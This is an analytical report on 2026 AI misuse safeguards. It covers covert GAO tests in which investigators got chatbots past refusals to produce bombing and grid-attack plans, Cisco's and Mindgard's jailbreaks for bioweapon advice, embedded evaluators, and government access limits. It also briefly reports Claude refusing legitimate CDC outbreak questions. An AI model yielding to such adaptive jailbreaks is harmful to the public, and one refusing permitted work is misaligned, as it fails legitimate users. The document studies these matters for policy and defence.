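Anthropic also promised to take part in a vulnerability clearinghouse that President Trump had ordered in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He issued the order on 2 June, a week before Fable 5 came out. Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May, after inviting AI executives to the signing.

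Section 2(d) gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form the clearinghouse with other agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Industry participation is voluntary. The clearinghouse's job is to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm that they are real, and help organisations prioritise and distribute repairs.

The clearinghouse therefore has a different purpose from the independent organisation that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose. If a jailbroken model found a flaw in a bank's software, the clearinghouse could help the bank repair it. The order gives the clearinghouse no explicit role in grading the jailbreak or making the model's developer fix it.

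Section 3 required agencies to develop a classified test of cyber capabilities within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government would help choose.

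The order states that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a new model. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department required a licence for foreign nationals to use Fable 5. This did not legally conflict with the order, because the department relied on existing export-control powers. But a developer that had read only the June order would have had little reason to expect such a restriction.

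### A wider industry proposal

Anthropic presented the CJS scale as an early draft and invited criticism from researchers, companies and governments. In November the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own rating system, modeled on CVSS. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. The Forum's proposal is more likely than one company's draft to give developers a common vocabulary, although its members are still writing a standard for their own models.

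## Outside tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Kimi, July to November 2026

Between July and November 2026, news reports and official documents described tests in which widely used chatbots gave dangerous help to Cisco, the security firm Mindgard and the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. In the same months, the Wall Street Journal and Anthropic described people who had sought such help outside any test.

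### Cisco's biology test

In July, Cisco researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the Wall Street Journal's account of the test. Unlike much of Cisco's May study, the test concerned an ability that developers' own frameworks treat as dangerous. OpenAI had rated GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 "High" for biological risk, a tier that calls for extra safeguards.

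A tester who held many conversations could accurately report that the safeguards had given way within five turns even if most attempts had failed, because five turns is only the length of a successful conversation. The number of turns also doesn't show whether the information was correct or went beyond what a textbook would provide.

The 88% attack success rate in the headline of Constantin's article almost certainly comes from Cisco's May study, in which the highest multi-turn rate was 88.30%. Cisco measured that rate on Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off, and Grok was not one of the three chatbots in the July account. The May attacks also included goals as mild as eliciting profanity. The 88% therefore does not indicate how often ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini will answer questions about biological weapons.

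### The GAO's covert tests

Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, asked the GAO to describe how people could use commercial AI products to threaten national security or cause economic harm. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written in response, is dated 16 October and was made public on 18 November. Investigators had tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in the spring. The developers did not know about the tests, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

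After talking to experts, the GAO chose two scenarios: a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid. It then randomly assigned the four most-used platforms as of April 2026, two to each scenario. The GAO labels the platforms A to D in its report and does not reveal which is which.

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the procedure in more detail. The investigators posed as ordinary people with little knowledge of AI. They used individual accounts, which were free at first, and later paid for subscriptions to three of the platforms to get higher usage limits. They began with prewritten prompts from NIST, the research organisation MITRE and academic studies. These prompts failed on all four platforms, and the investigators then improvised, basing each new request on the previous answers. They planned to stop once a platform produced potentially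 feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any.

Every platform produced such information in under 12 hours, though GAO cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Every platform's safeguards also refused a request, removed information or suspended an account at some point, but the investigators got past them with what the report calls common techniques.

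All four platforms would therefore have scored perfectly on a benchmark of only the prewritten prompts. This shows how a fixed test can miss what an adaptive tester finds. The effect of conversation itself is still unclear, though, because the investigators also changed their methods and made many more attempts after the first prompts failed.

The GAO also checked the answers, which many jailbreak studies do not do. It consulted a bomb squad commander from a large city's fire department, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Brinsa adds that it consulted a specialist in electricity reliability and that investigators checked some practical details in person. They did not build a device or attack anything, and safety and time constraints kept them from verifying every step.

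According to Brinsa, the GAO used "viable" to mean that someone could probably act on a plan based on the information. The attack's success would still depend on circumstances such as police action. The expert checks are good evidence that the answers were hazardous as well as disallowed.

### What four successes can and cannot show

Four successful tests refute any claim that these safeguards reliably stopped a persistent user in spring 2026, but they are much weaker evidence of how often such a user would succeed. A single test could succeed even if a platform's safeguards failed in only 5% of tests like these.

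If the GAO had the same chance of success on each of the four platforms, that chance would have to be about 47% for it to succeed on all four one time in 20 (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). So the GAO was probably not just lucky, unless the platforms differed greatly. The 47% applies to a whole test of up to 24 working hours, and the success rate of a single prompt could be very low.

GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, and states that the platforms combined it into workable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". Some saving of time is plausible, because chatbots are good at gathering scattered material. But GAO timed only people who used AI. To measure uplift, it would have needed a second group with the same task and the same number of hours, but with only a search engine. Without that comparison, the tests can't show how much time the platforms saved.

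The investigators' skill also matters. They posed as people who knew little about AI, but they were professional investigators with a clear brief and days to work on it. An amateur might give up after the first refusals or fail to recognise which answers were useful. A trained attacker might need less help than the investigators did, so each kind of user would need a separate test.

Readers also cannot rank the platforms from these results, because each platform had only one test, and two faced one scenario while two faced the other. If platform A had seemed more cooperative than platform C, the difference could have come from the subject or the investigator's choices as much as from the model. Random assignment kept the GAO from choosing an easier scenario for a particular company, but four platforms were too few for it to even out differences in subject or investigator's choices.

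The GAO's scenarios involved conventional explosives and physical attacks on the grid, which mostly fall outside the categories in companies' safety frameworks. Developers have concentrated on other dangers, so the GAO may not have encountered their strongest classifiers. Its results are therefore poor evidence about safeguards against biological weapons, but they suggest that the frameworks leave out some ways of causing serious harm.

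Hassan drew a stronger conclusion, saying in a statement quoted by FedScoop that a terrorist could obtain "a concrete playbook" for a deadly attack in less than 12 hours. The GAO's investigators obtained usable plans in that time, but their tests do not show how many would-be attackers could do the same, or how many would gain nothing from a chatbot.

### How the companies responded

In written comments to the GAO, all four companies pointed to their existing policies, acknowledged that safeguards cannot stop every misuse, and said they had improved their products since the tests. Anthropic wrote that it designs safeguards "on the assumption that any single protection can be defeated", according to FedScoop. It also objected to comparing the models, which would be a strong objection if the GAO had ranked them.

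According to Brinsa, OpenAI replied that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found three that fell short of its current policy. By the usual measure, this is an attack success rate of 0.9%, yet ChatGPT was one of the four platforms that gave the GAO usable information.

Two explanations could reconcile those findings. The three faulty answers may have contained the crucial information, in which case better screening of individual answers might have prevented the failure. Or much of the plan may have come from the other 322 answers, each acceptable under OpenAI's policy. Such screening would do little about that problem, which Glukhov and colleagues described. OpenAI's count fits both explanations, so someone would have to read the transcripts to find out which is right.

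Kevin Walsh, who directs the GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, described a similar discussion with a company he did not name. Its representatives said that, of more than 300 prompts, the model had given benign answers to a third, refused a third and redirected the rest towards something less harmful. Walsh agreed that this was "almost showing off their safeguards", but said the GAO had still obtained what it was after. He was judging the result of the whole exercise rather than individual answers.

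The platforms' records led to some action, but only after the investigators had their answers. One company suspended the investigators' account after testing had ended, and two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day. Brinsa reports that the GAO could not tell whether the deletions were safeguards or errors.

The GAO handled its findings in a way that partly resembled coordinated disclosure. It interviewed officials from all four companies, left the prompts and detailed results out of the public version, and, according to ABC News, shared its findings with the companies on request. A software tester, however, would normally report a serious flaw without being asked. The GAO's summary does not date the interviews, so it is unclear how long the companies had to make fixes before November.

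The companies have promised improvements, but their models still need a second test. The models have changed since the spring, and Anthropic released Fable 5, which has a much wider safety margin, only in June. The GAO could find out whether the changes made a difference by repeating the four tests with the same time limit.

Congress may examine the findings soon. Hassan is due to take over the Senate's homeland security committee in January, and one of her first hearings will be on AI risks, according to *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026).

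### Mindgard's report on Kimi

Mindgard, an AI security testing company, had more trouble getting a developer's attention. In July it jailbroke two models from the Chinese company Moonshot, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, and obtained advice on making biological weapons and carrying out assassinations. It emailed Moonshot on 27 July and again a week later.

Mindgard said Moonshot made contact only after the BBC asked it for comment in September (bdnews24, *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits*, 2026, relaying the BBC's reporting). Mindgard had published its findings on 12 September, nearly seven weeks after its first email. Barton-Cooper had a similar experience with xAI in 2025. Both cases suggest that private reporting works badly when a developer has assigned nobody to read the reports.

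By the end of September, Moonshot was conducting an internal review and discussing the findings with Mindgard. The company told the BBC that it saw outside input "as a key pillar for building better and safer AI", according to Albanian Daily News' *Chinese AI tool Told Researchers How to Make Bioweapons* (2026), which carried the BBC's story. Moonshot has not announced the review's results.

Moonshot also told Mindgard that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in internal tests. This doesn't contradict Mindgard's finding, since the platforms in the GAO's tests refused every prewritten prompt but complied later. To answer Mindgard, Moonshot would have to report how its models respond to the jailbreak itself and to variations on it.

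It is less clear how dangerous the answers were. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said that a jailbroken Kimi would volunteer advice on other harmful subjects and become "inventive and creative". That is good evidence that the jailbreak had disabled Kimi's refusals on many topics, as a universal jailbreak would. But an inventive answer about biology may be wrong, since Nikolić and colleagues found that jailbreaks can make a model less accurate. A specialist would need to check Kimi's answers before anyone could call them hazardous. Mindgard, like Cisco, also has a commercial interest in showing that models need outside testing.

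### Restricting a model that people can download

The effect of Moonshot's review depends on who has copies of the models. bdnews24 describes Kimi as open-weight but does not discuss the two models separately. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) describes K3 as openly available to developers. K3 Swarm is harder to classify because, even if people can download K3, they may not be able to download everything in the Swarm version.

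The distinction affects which of the problems in Mindgard's report Moonshot can fix. Mindgard believed, for example, that hackers could use a compromised K2.6 to run code on Moonshot's computing infrastructure and reach the internet from there. Moonshot controls that infrastructure, so it could fix that problem for every user at once. It could also add classifiers to its hosted chatbot and ban accounts.

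None of this would affect a copy on someone else's computer. Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline for everyone because the model ran on servers the company controlled, but a similar government order could not recall the downloaded copies of Kimi.

A restriction could still make an open-weight model less convenient to use. Large models need expensive hardware, so many people rent access to them from cloud companies, and a government could require those companies to screen requests or stop offering a particular model. This would mainly deter casual users, because a well-funded group could buy or rent its own hardware, perhaps in another country.

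A developer that finds a dangerous ability in an unreleased model can withhold the parameters, remove some of the knowledge or offer the model only through its own service. Once people have downloaded the model, the developer can apply these restrictions only to later models. Developers of open-weight models therefore have more reason than others to allow outside testing before release, when a finding like Mindgard's could still change what they publish.

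Open-weight models also limit what governments can achieve by restricting closed ones. If a downloadable model can do the same dangerous task, blocking Fable 5 may do little more than make an attacker switch models. Anthropic made this point in June, when it reported that Kimi K2.7 could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. However, the argument has to be made separately for each task, because the fact that two models can both do a simple task is weak evidence that both can do a hard one. A restriction that delays attackers by some months may also give defenders time to repair their systems.

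### People who asked outside a test

In July the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of users around the world had asked ChatGPT and similar models about poisons and biological weapons. Some received detailed, step-by-step instructions that an average high-school student could follow, according to the summary in Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026). Constantin adds that biology experts judged some answers "dangerously accurate".

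The report covers real users, which makes it valuable in a way that red-team results cannot be, but also makes the cases harder to interpret. People who ask about poisons may be writing a novel, studying, testing the chatbot or planning a crime. In one case the purpose seemed clear, because the user expressed a wish to kill their parents after receiving instructions for making a poison. A safeguard that judged only the first request would not have had this evidence, but a monitor that followed the whole conversation could have raised an alarm.

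Even when experts judge an answer accurate, the user may not be able to carry it out. In the 153-person laboratory trial, people with AI did no better at completing the core tasks than people without it, though the trial used 2025 models and involved work on viruses. Some poisons may take less skill to make. The number of users who asked also can't be used to estimate how many tried to make anything.

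Digi.no notes that companies usually ban people who ask such questions, but that no US law directly requires companies to alert the authorities. A banned user can still open an account elsewhere or use the instructions already received. If companies routinely reported these users, investigators would have to sort through them all, though most may have no harmful plan.

The same accounts say Claude also refused legitimate questions. During a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship, it refused questions from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention if they contained the word "pathogen". A block on that word would hinder many people who work to stop outbreaks, and an attacker could avoid it by using another word.

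Anthropic's evidence concerns a very different group of users, whom Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes as scientists. The company's threat report, published on 10 September, includes five cases between December and August in which they used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. In two cases they wanted help with gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen more capable in order to study it (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*).

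Anthropic acknowledged that intent is difficult to determine in such cases, because the research can have beneficial uses and sophisticated users can hide their motives. It concluded from the five cases that significant dual-use research has links to "state actors of concern" who routinely get around its access controls. It did not present the cases as evidence of "the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". Outsiders cannot easily check its conclusion, which depends on the company's own records and its judgement of who the users were. The cases include only activity that Anthropic detected.

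| Evidence | Intent | Accuracy of the answers | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's July test | Simulated | Not established by the count of turns | None, as a test |
| GAO's covert tests | Simulated | Experts found the plans viable, with some steps unchecked | None, as a test |
| Mindgard's test of Kimi | Simulated | Not established by the jailbreak | None, as a test |
| Wall Street Journal's report on users | Violent in at least one case, often uncertain | Experts judged some answers accurate | Not established by the conversations |
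| Anthropic's five cases | Uncertain, with suspected state links | Not established by the disclosure | Potential contribution to weapons development |

The clearest connection to actual violence comes from outside biology. Authorities have said that gunmen used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida and Canada, according to ABC News. How much the AI contributed remains uncertain, since a person can plan a shooting without it.

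Real users therefore differ from the people the testers imitate. The GAO's investigators posed as amateurs, who might well be stopped by a refusal or a vague answer. The scientists in Anthropic's cases already had expertise, so they could ask narrow technical questions, judge the answers and combine them. Their requests would look much like those of any other laboratory, so a classifier given only the text would have little evidence to distinguish them.

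Anthropic therefore argues that safeguards for advanced biology must use information about the account and the institution behind it, and that developers must keep enough data to detect misuse. The five cases support this argument but also show a weakness in it, because the users who most concern Anthropic already evade its access controls. Stricter checks would have to establish who is really behind an account, and they would not prevent the same scientists from running a model in their own laboratory.

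## Rules on access and reporting, September to December 2026

Between June and December 2026, developers and US officials responded to findings that models gave dangerous help with measures ranging from a small change in a classifier to a government order that took a model offline. In the autumn, outside evaluators began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and the two companies disclosed that their models had found weaknesses in widely used encryption. Members of Congress proposed a legal power to block dangerous models.

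### From a blocked request to a government order

The table lists the main restrictions, roughly from narrowest to widest.

| Restriction | Who decides | How fast it acts | Who bears the cost | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking one behaviour | Developer | Seconds per request, but days or weeks to train a new block | People with similar legitimate requests | The developer adjusts the classifier |
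| Sending a request to a weaker model | Developer | Seconds | The same people, who get a weaker answer | The user gets verified access |
| Closing an account | Developer | Often after the user has the answers | One user or organisation | The developer reverses its decision |
| Admitting only vetted users | Developer, sometimes with government approval | As long as vetting takes | Everyone outside the list, especially small organisations | A successful application or a general release |
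| Delaying release | Developer, sometimes at the government's request | Before any customer has access | Everyone who would have used the model | The developer releases the model |
| Government order | In June 2026, the Commerce Department | Hours | Potentially every user | The department or a court lifts it |

Users can appeal most of these decisions only to the company that made them. This matters little for a blocked request, because the user can rephrase it or try another model. Losing an account is more serious for an honest researcher than for an attacker, who can open another one.

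The June export control on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 took effect quickly but affected many people who posed no danger. Defense One (2026) cited an official as saying that even the red teams of the National Security Agency (NSA) had lost access to Mythos, because their authority to use it came through Anthropic's Project Glasswing. By then the programme had about 150 member organisations in more than 15 countries.

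### Fable 5.2 for everyone, Mythos 5.2 by application

In November Anthropic again released one model as two products. Anyone can buy Claude Fable 5.2, but only applicants Anthropic has verified can use Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, security teams apply through a Cyber Verification Program and biologists through a Life Sciences Verification Program.

Most Claude applications automatically pass flagged cybersecurity queries to Opus 4.8, as with Fable 5, but flagged biology queries now go to the newer Opus 5. Businesses that connect their own software to the model have to set up this fallback themselves. Anthropic had also updated Fable 5's biology safeguards to substantially reduce false positives, which helped people with legitimate questions without making them apply for anything.

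The safeguards seem to reduce performance only slightly on average. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its safeguards on and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The reduction can still be larger for the people the verification programmes are meant to serve, and some of them, such as lone maintainers of free software, may struggle to prove their credentials.

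Anthropic also published scores for Opus 5.5, the cheaper model it recommends for most everyday work. Without safeguards, Opus 5.5 did better than Mythos 5.1, the previous restricted model, on three tests of sensitive abilities.

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5, no safeguards | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench (cybersecurity) | 61.7% | 67.6% | 76.3% |
| CVE Rediscovery (cybersecurity) | 78.3% | 81.3% | 89.6% |
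| Designing proteins that bind to a target | 79.1% | 82.6% | 85.1% |

A rule that restricted only models called Mythos would therefore soon miss equally strong abilities in other models. Anthropic's cyber programme avoids this by also covering the advanced cyber abilities of Opus 5.5 and the smaller Sonnet 5.5, so customers can buy either model without getting those abilities.

Anthropic is preparing a system for businesses that object to its 30-day retention of their data. The system would run automated monitoring on records stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 without any retention, which protects their privacy but leaves no records for cross-session monitoring.

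### Limits set before release

OpenAI also separates general use from access to the strongest abilities. On 1 September it said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that it would soon release the model broadly. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that only trusted testers would get Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities at first. OpenAI's framework had called for halting development at that tier unless stronger protections were in place, so the limit on access was presumably part of the company's case for proceeding.

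Developers use vetting to learn who is asking a dual-use question, which they cannot tell from the question alone. They still have to monitor approved users, because an employee of an approved organisation could later misuse the access, and an intruder who takes over a vetted account gains its privileges.

In June 2026, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners before any wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The administration was still building a framework for testing new models at the time, so OpenAI could not have known in advance what standard GPT-5.6 had to meet.

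Such requests may be more common than the public record suggests. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down. He adds that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. He does not name the models or say what legal power, if any, officials used. The June executive order on AI created no mandatory licence for new models, so the companies may have agreed voluntarily, though a company that depends on the government's goodwill may find it hard to refuse.

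VandeHei considers the NSA's involvement smart and proactive. Secrecy has one clear benefit, because announcing a dangerous ability could lead attackers to look for it in other models. But it also prevents customers from objecting to a restriction and researchers from checking whether the danger was real. After the Fable 5 order, by contrast, the affected companies, outside specialists and members of Congress could challenge the government's reasons.

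### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers have usually seen only what a developer chose to show them. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had begun to receive this access. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

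Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic wants to narrow the gap between what it and evaluators know about its systems. Their access could uncover findings that a jailbreak test would miss, such as an internal warning about a weakness that nobody outside had thought to look for.

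METR publishes its own results. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto them but can require redactions. Two METR publications of 5 November are early examples of this arrangement. They concern the use of AI to speed up AI research rather than misuse by customers, but findings about misuse would raise the same conflict between publication and confidentiality.

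For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

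Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, which is much better than leaving the omissions unmarked, but they have to trust METR's reading of evidence they cannot see. This requires a lot of trust because METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

The other publication shows that METR can disagree with its host in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted the company's view that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could publish that judgement, but it was up to Anthropic whether to act on it.

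This lack of authority is central to criticism of the arrangement. A month before it began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff, too little independence and no power that Anthropic could not take away. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges pointed out that the rules for accountants would probably treat such ties as a conflict of interest.

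Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The evaluators have similar access but not similar powers, because a bank supervisor acts for a regulator that can compel changes, and the bank cannot send the supervisor away. METR's published disagreement is some evidence of independence in practice, but a company that disliked a more damaging finding could still end the arrangement, although this would do some harm to its reputation.

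OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

A delay gives the company time to repair a flaw, but it can leave other companies with the same flaw exposed. METR now works with both OpenAI and Anthropic, and a jailbreak it found at one might work at the other. If METR had to keep the finding confidential while the first company made its repairs, the second would have no reason to start its own. An agreement could solve this by letting evaluators privately warn other developers, as Anthropic already allows for people who report Fable jailbreaks through its public programme.

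Publication is also a slow way to inform a government. An evaluator who discovered an urgent danger might have to wait for redactions before publishing, and in the meantime officials who could protect hospitals or banks would not know about it. Anthropic's June promise to notify officials of significant jailbreaks depends on the company's judgement. If embedded evaluators could contact officials directly, governments would not have to rely on that judgement.

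### Weaknesses in encryption

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. By their own account, both companies promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

The models had found flaws in mathematics that other people's systems rely on, so neither company could fix the problem by changing a classifier. Nobody had bypassed a safeguard. The remedy is for everyone to move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. The companies said these methods rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. They had planned to spend several years on their own move, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, starting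 with critical systems.

Meanwhile, the companies restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their methods. They also began adding safeguards to stop commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The limits on internal models matter because an employee or an intruder could otherwise ask those models the same questions.

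Anthropic had been more open about results that did not threaten systems in use. In July it published two attacks found with Claude Mythos Preview, described in its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents. The other worked on a version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, that scrambles data in fewer rounds than the full version.

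On 30 November Anthropic also published research on lattice cryptography, the basis of some post-quantum methods. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, explained that the new attack in this research would need quantum computing on an astronomical scale to threaten today's systems. Other cryptographers could check the work in both publications, which gave attackers little immediate benefit. Publishing the method behind the undisclosed findings, however, could help attackers long before most organisations had replaced the affected systems.

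Confusion between the published and unpublished findings also caused problems. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) calls the disclosure messy because neither the companies nor the government identified the affected standards or explained how badly the flaws damaged them. People online speculated that attackers could soon break into banks. In *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, Wheatley (2026) reports that Bitcoin lost more than 20% of its value after news of the findings on 4 December.

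If the authorities had named the affected standards, organisations would have known what to replace first, but hostile researchers would also have known where to look. General advice to move to post-quantum methods avoids that risk, but an organisation that does not know whether its systems are affected may put off an expensive change.

The official assessment was also slightly narrower than the companies'. On 2 December the NSA and two other US cyber bodies said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned, which, taken literally, does not rule out an immediate threat to a few targets. Three days later, the companies said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public.

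### The reported request for a pause

The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic several weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei, citing his own conversations in Washington and San Francisco, also reported that the administration had asked for a pause, but said it was unclear whether every company complied.

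VandeHei adds that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told both the NSA and CAISI about their progress. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. The risk of theft is the best reason for a pause, since even unfinished research could be useful to a thief, and each further advance would add to what could be stolen.

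Accounts of what happened next conflict. Wheatley reports that Anthropic stopped in October, and OpenAI and Google in November, at the NSA's request. But the same article dates the order to the week before 6 December, when all three had supposedly already stopped. The dates would fit if the NSA first asked informally and later asked more firmly, though Wheatley does not describe two requests. The joint statement of 5 December does not mention a pause. By 8 December the NSA was disputing reports that it had asked for one, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

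The NSA may want lasting controls. Wheatley relays a Reuters report, based on two unnamed sources, that the agency intends to require researchers at private AI companies to get US security clearances before continuing such work. It would also demand to see new code-breaking discoveries first and limit commercial models' ability to find weaknesses in encryption. Reuters could not establish how broadly the rules would apply or how the NSA would enforce them on theoretical research.

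A clearance rule would create some of the same difficulties as the June export control. The companies employ researchers from many countries, and foreign staff might lose access even to work they wrote themselves. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". He also pointed to a conflict between the NSA's two jobs, protecting American systems and spying on foreign ones. The agency might prefer to keep a weakness secret in order to use it.

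Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports close coordination with security agencies. She accepts that researchers may need to withhold a finding while others assess it and prepare a defence, but she opposes slowing the research itself. People trust a cryptographic system because many researchers have tried to break it and failed. She also argues that mathematical discoveries cannot be kept within national borders or a handful of laboratories. If a hostile country would find the same weakness anyway, defenders are better off finding it first.

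Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the field as a co-founder of Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, though her argument does not depend on it. The argument's strength depends on how soon others could make the same discovery. Some experts quoted by Reuters put the best Chinese models only about 90 days behind the leading American ones. If that lead applied to cryptography, a rival might match the December findings by early March 2027, before the companies expect to finish replacing their own systems. A pause would then do little to prevent the discovery and could delay warnings about further weaknesses. If the findings took much more computing power or expertise than a rival had, limiting the work to a small, well-guarded team would delay the rival for longer.

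### Three proposals in Congress

The government learned of the encryption findings from the companies, which then negotiated the restrictions with officials in private. Three proposals in Congress would give a new regulator in the Commerce Department a formal role. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None had become law by 4 December.

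All three would set up evaluations of frontier models, but dangerous findings would probably reach the government in different ways. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so they would have to make their case to the government. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could learn of a danger before the company decided to report it. Transformer's account describes neither feature in the FRONTIER Act, so under that act the government would most likely learn of dangers through the evaluations.

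The proposals agree that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, but the MONITOR Act differs in what happens if officials do nothing. If a law requires approval, the developer cannot release a model until the regulator approves it, whereas a regulator that only has the power to block must act to stop a release. Requiring approval therefore gives more protection against dangers that officials are slow to notice, but it means their delays do more harm to legitimate users.

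The SAFE AI Act would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, so it could act before a dangerous model existed. Its embedded officials would have a stronger position than METR has at Anthropic, because the law would give them access, whereas METR needs the company's consent.

Placing the regulator in the Commerce Department could leave it short of expertise. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team the best models. He may underrate CAISI's experience, but a new regulator would probably still need the NSA's help with cryptography. Any of the proposals would also take time to have an effect. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028.
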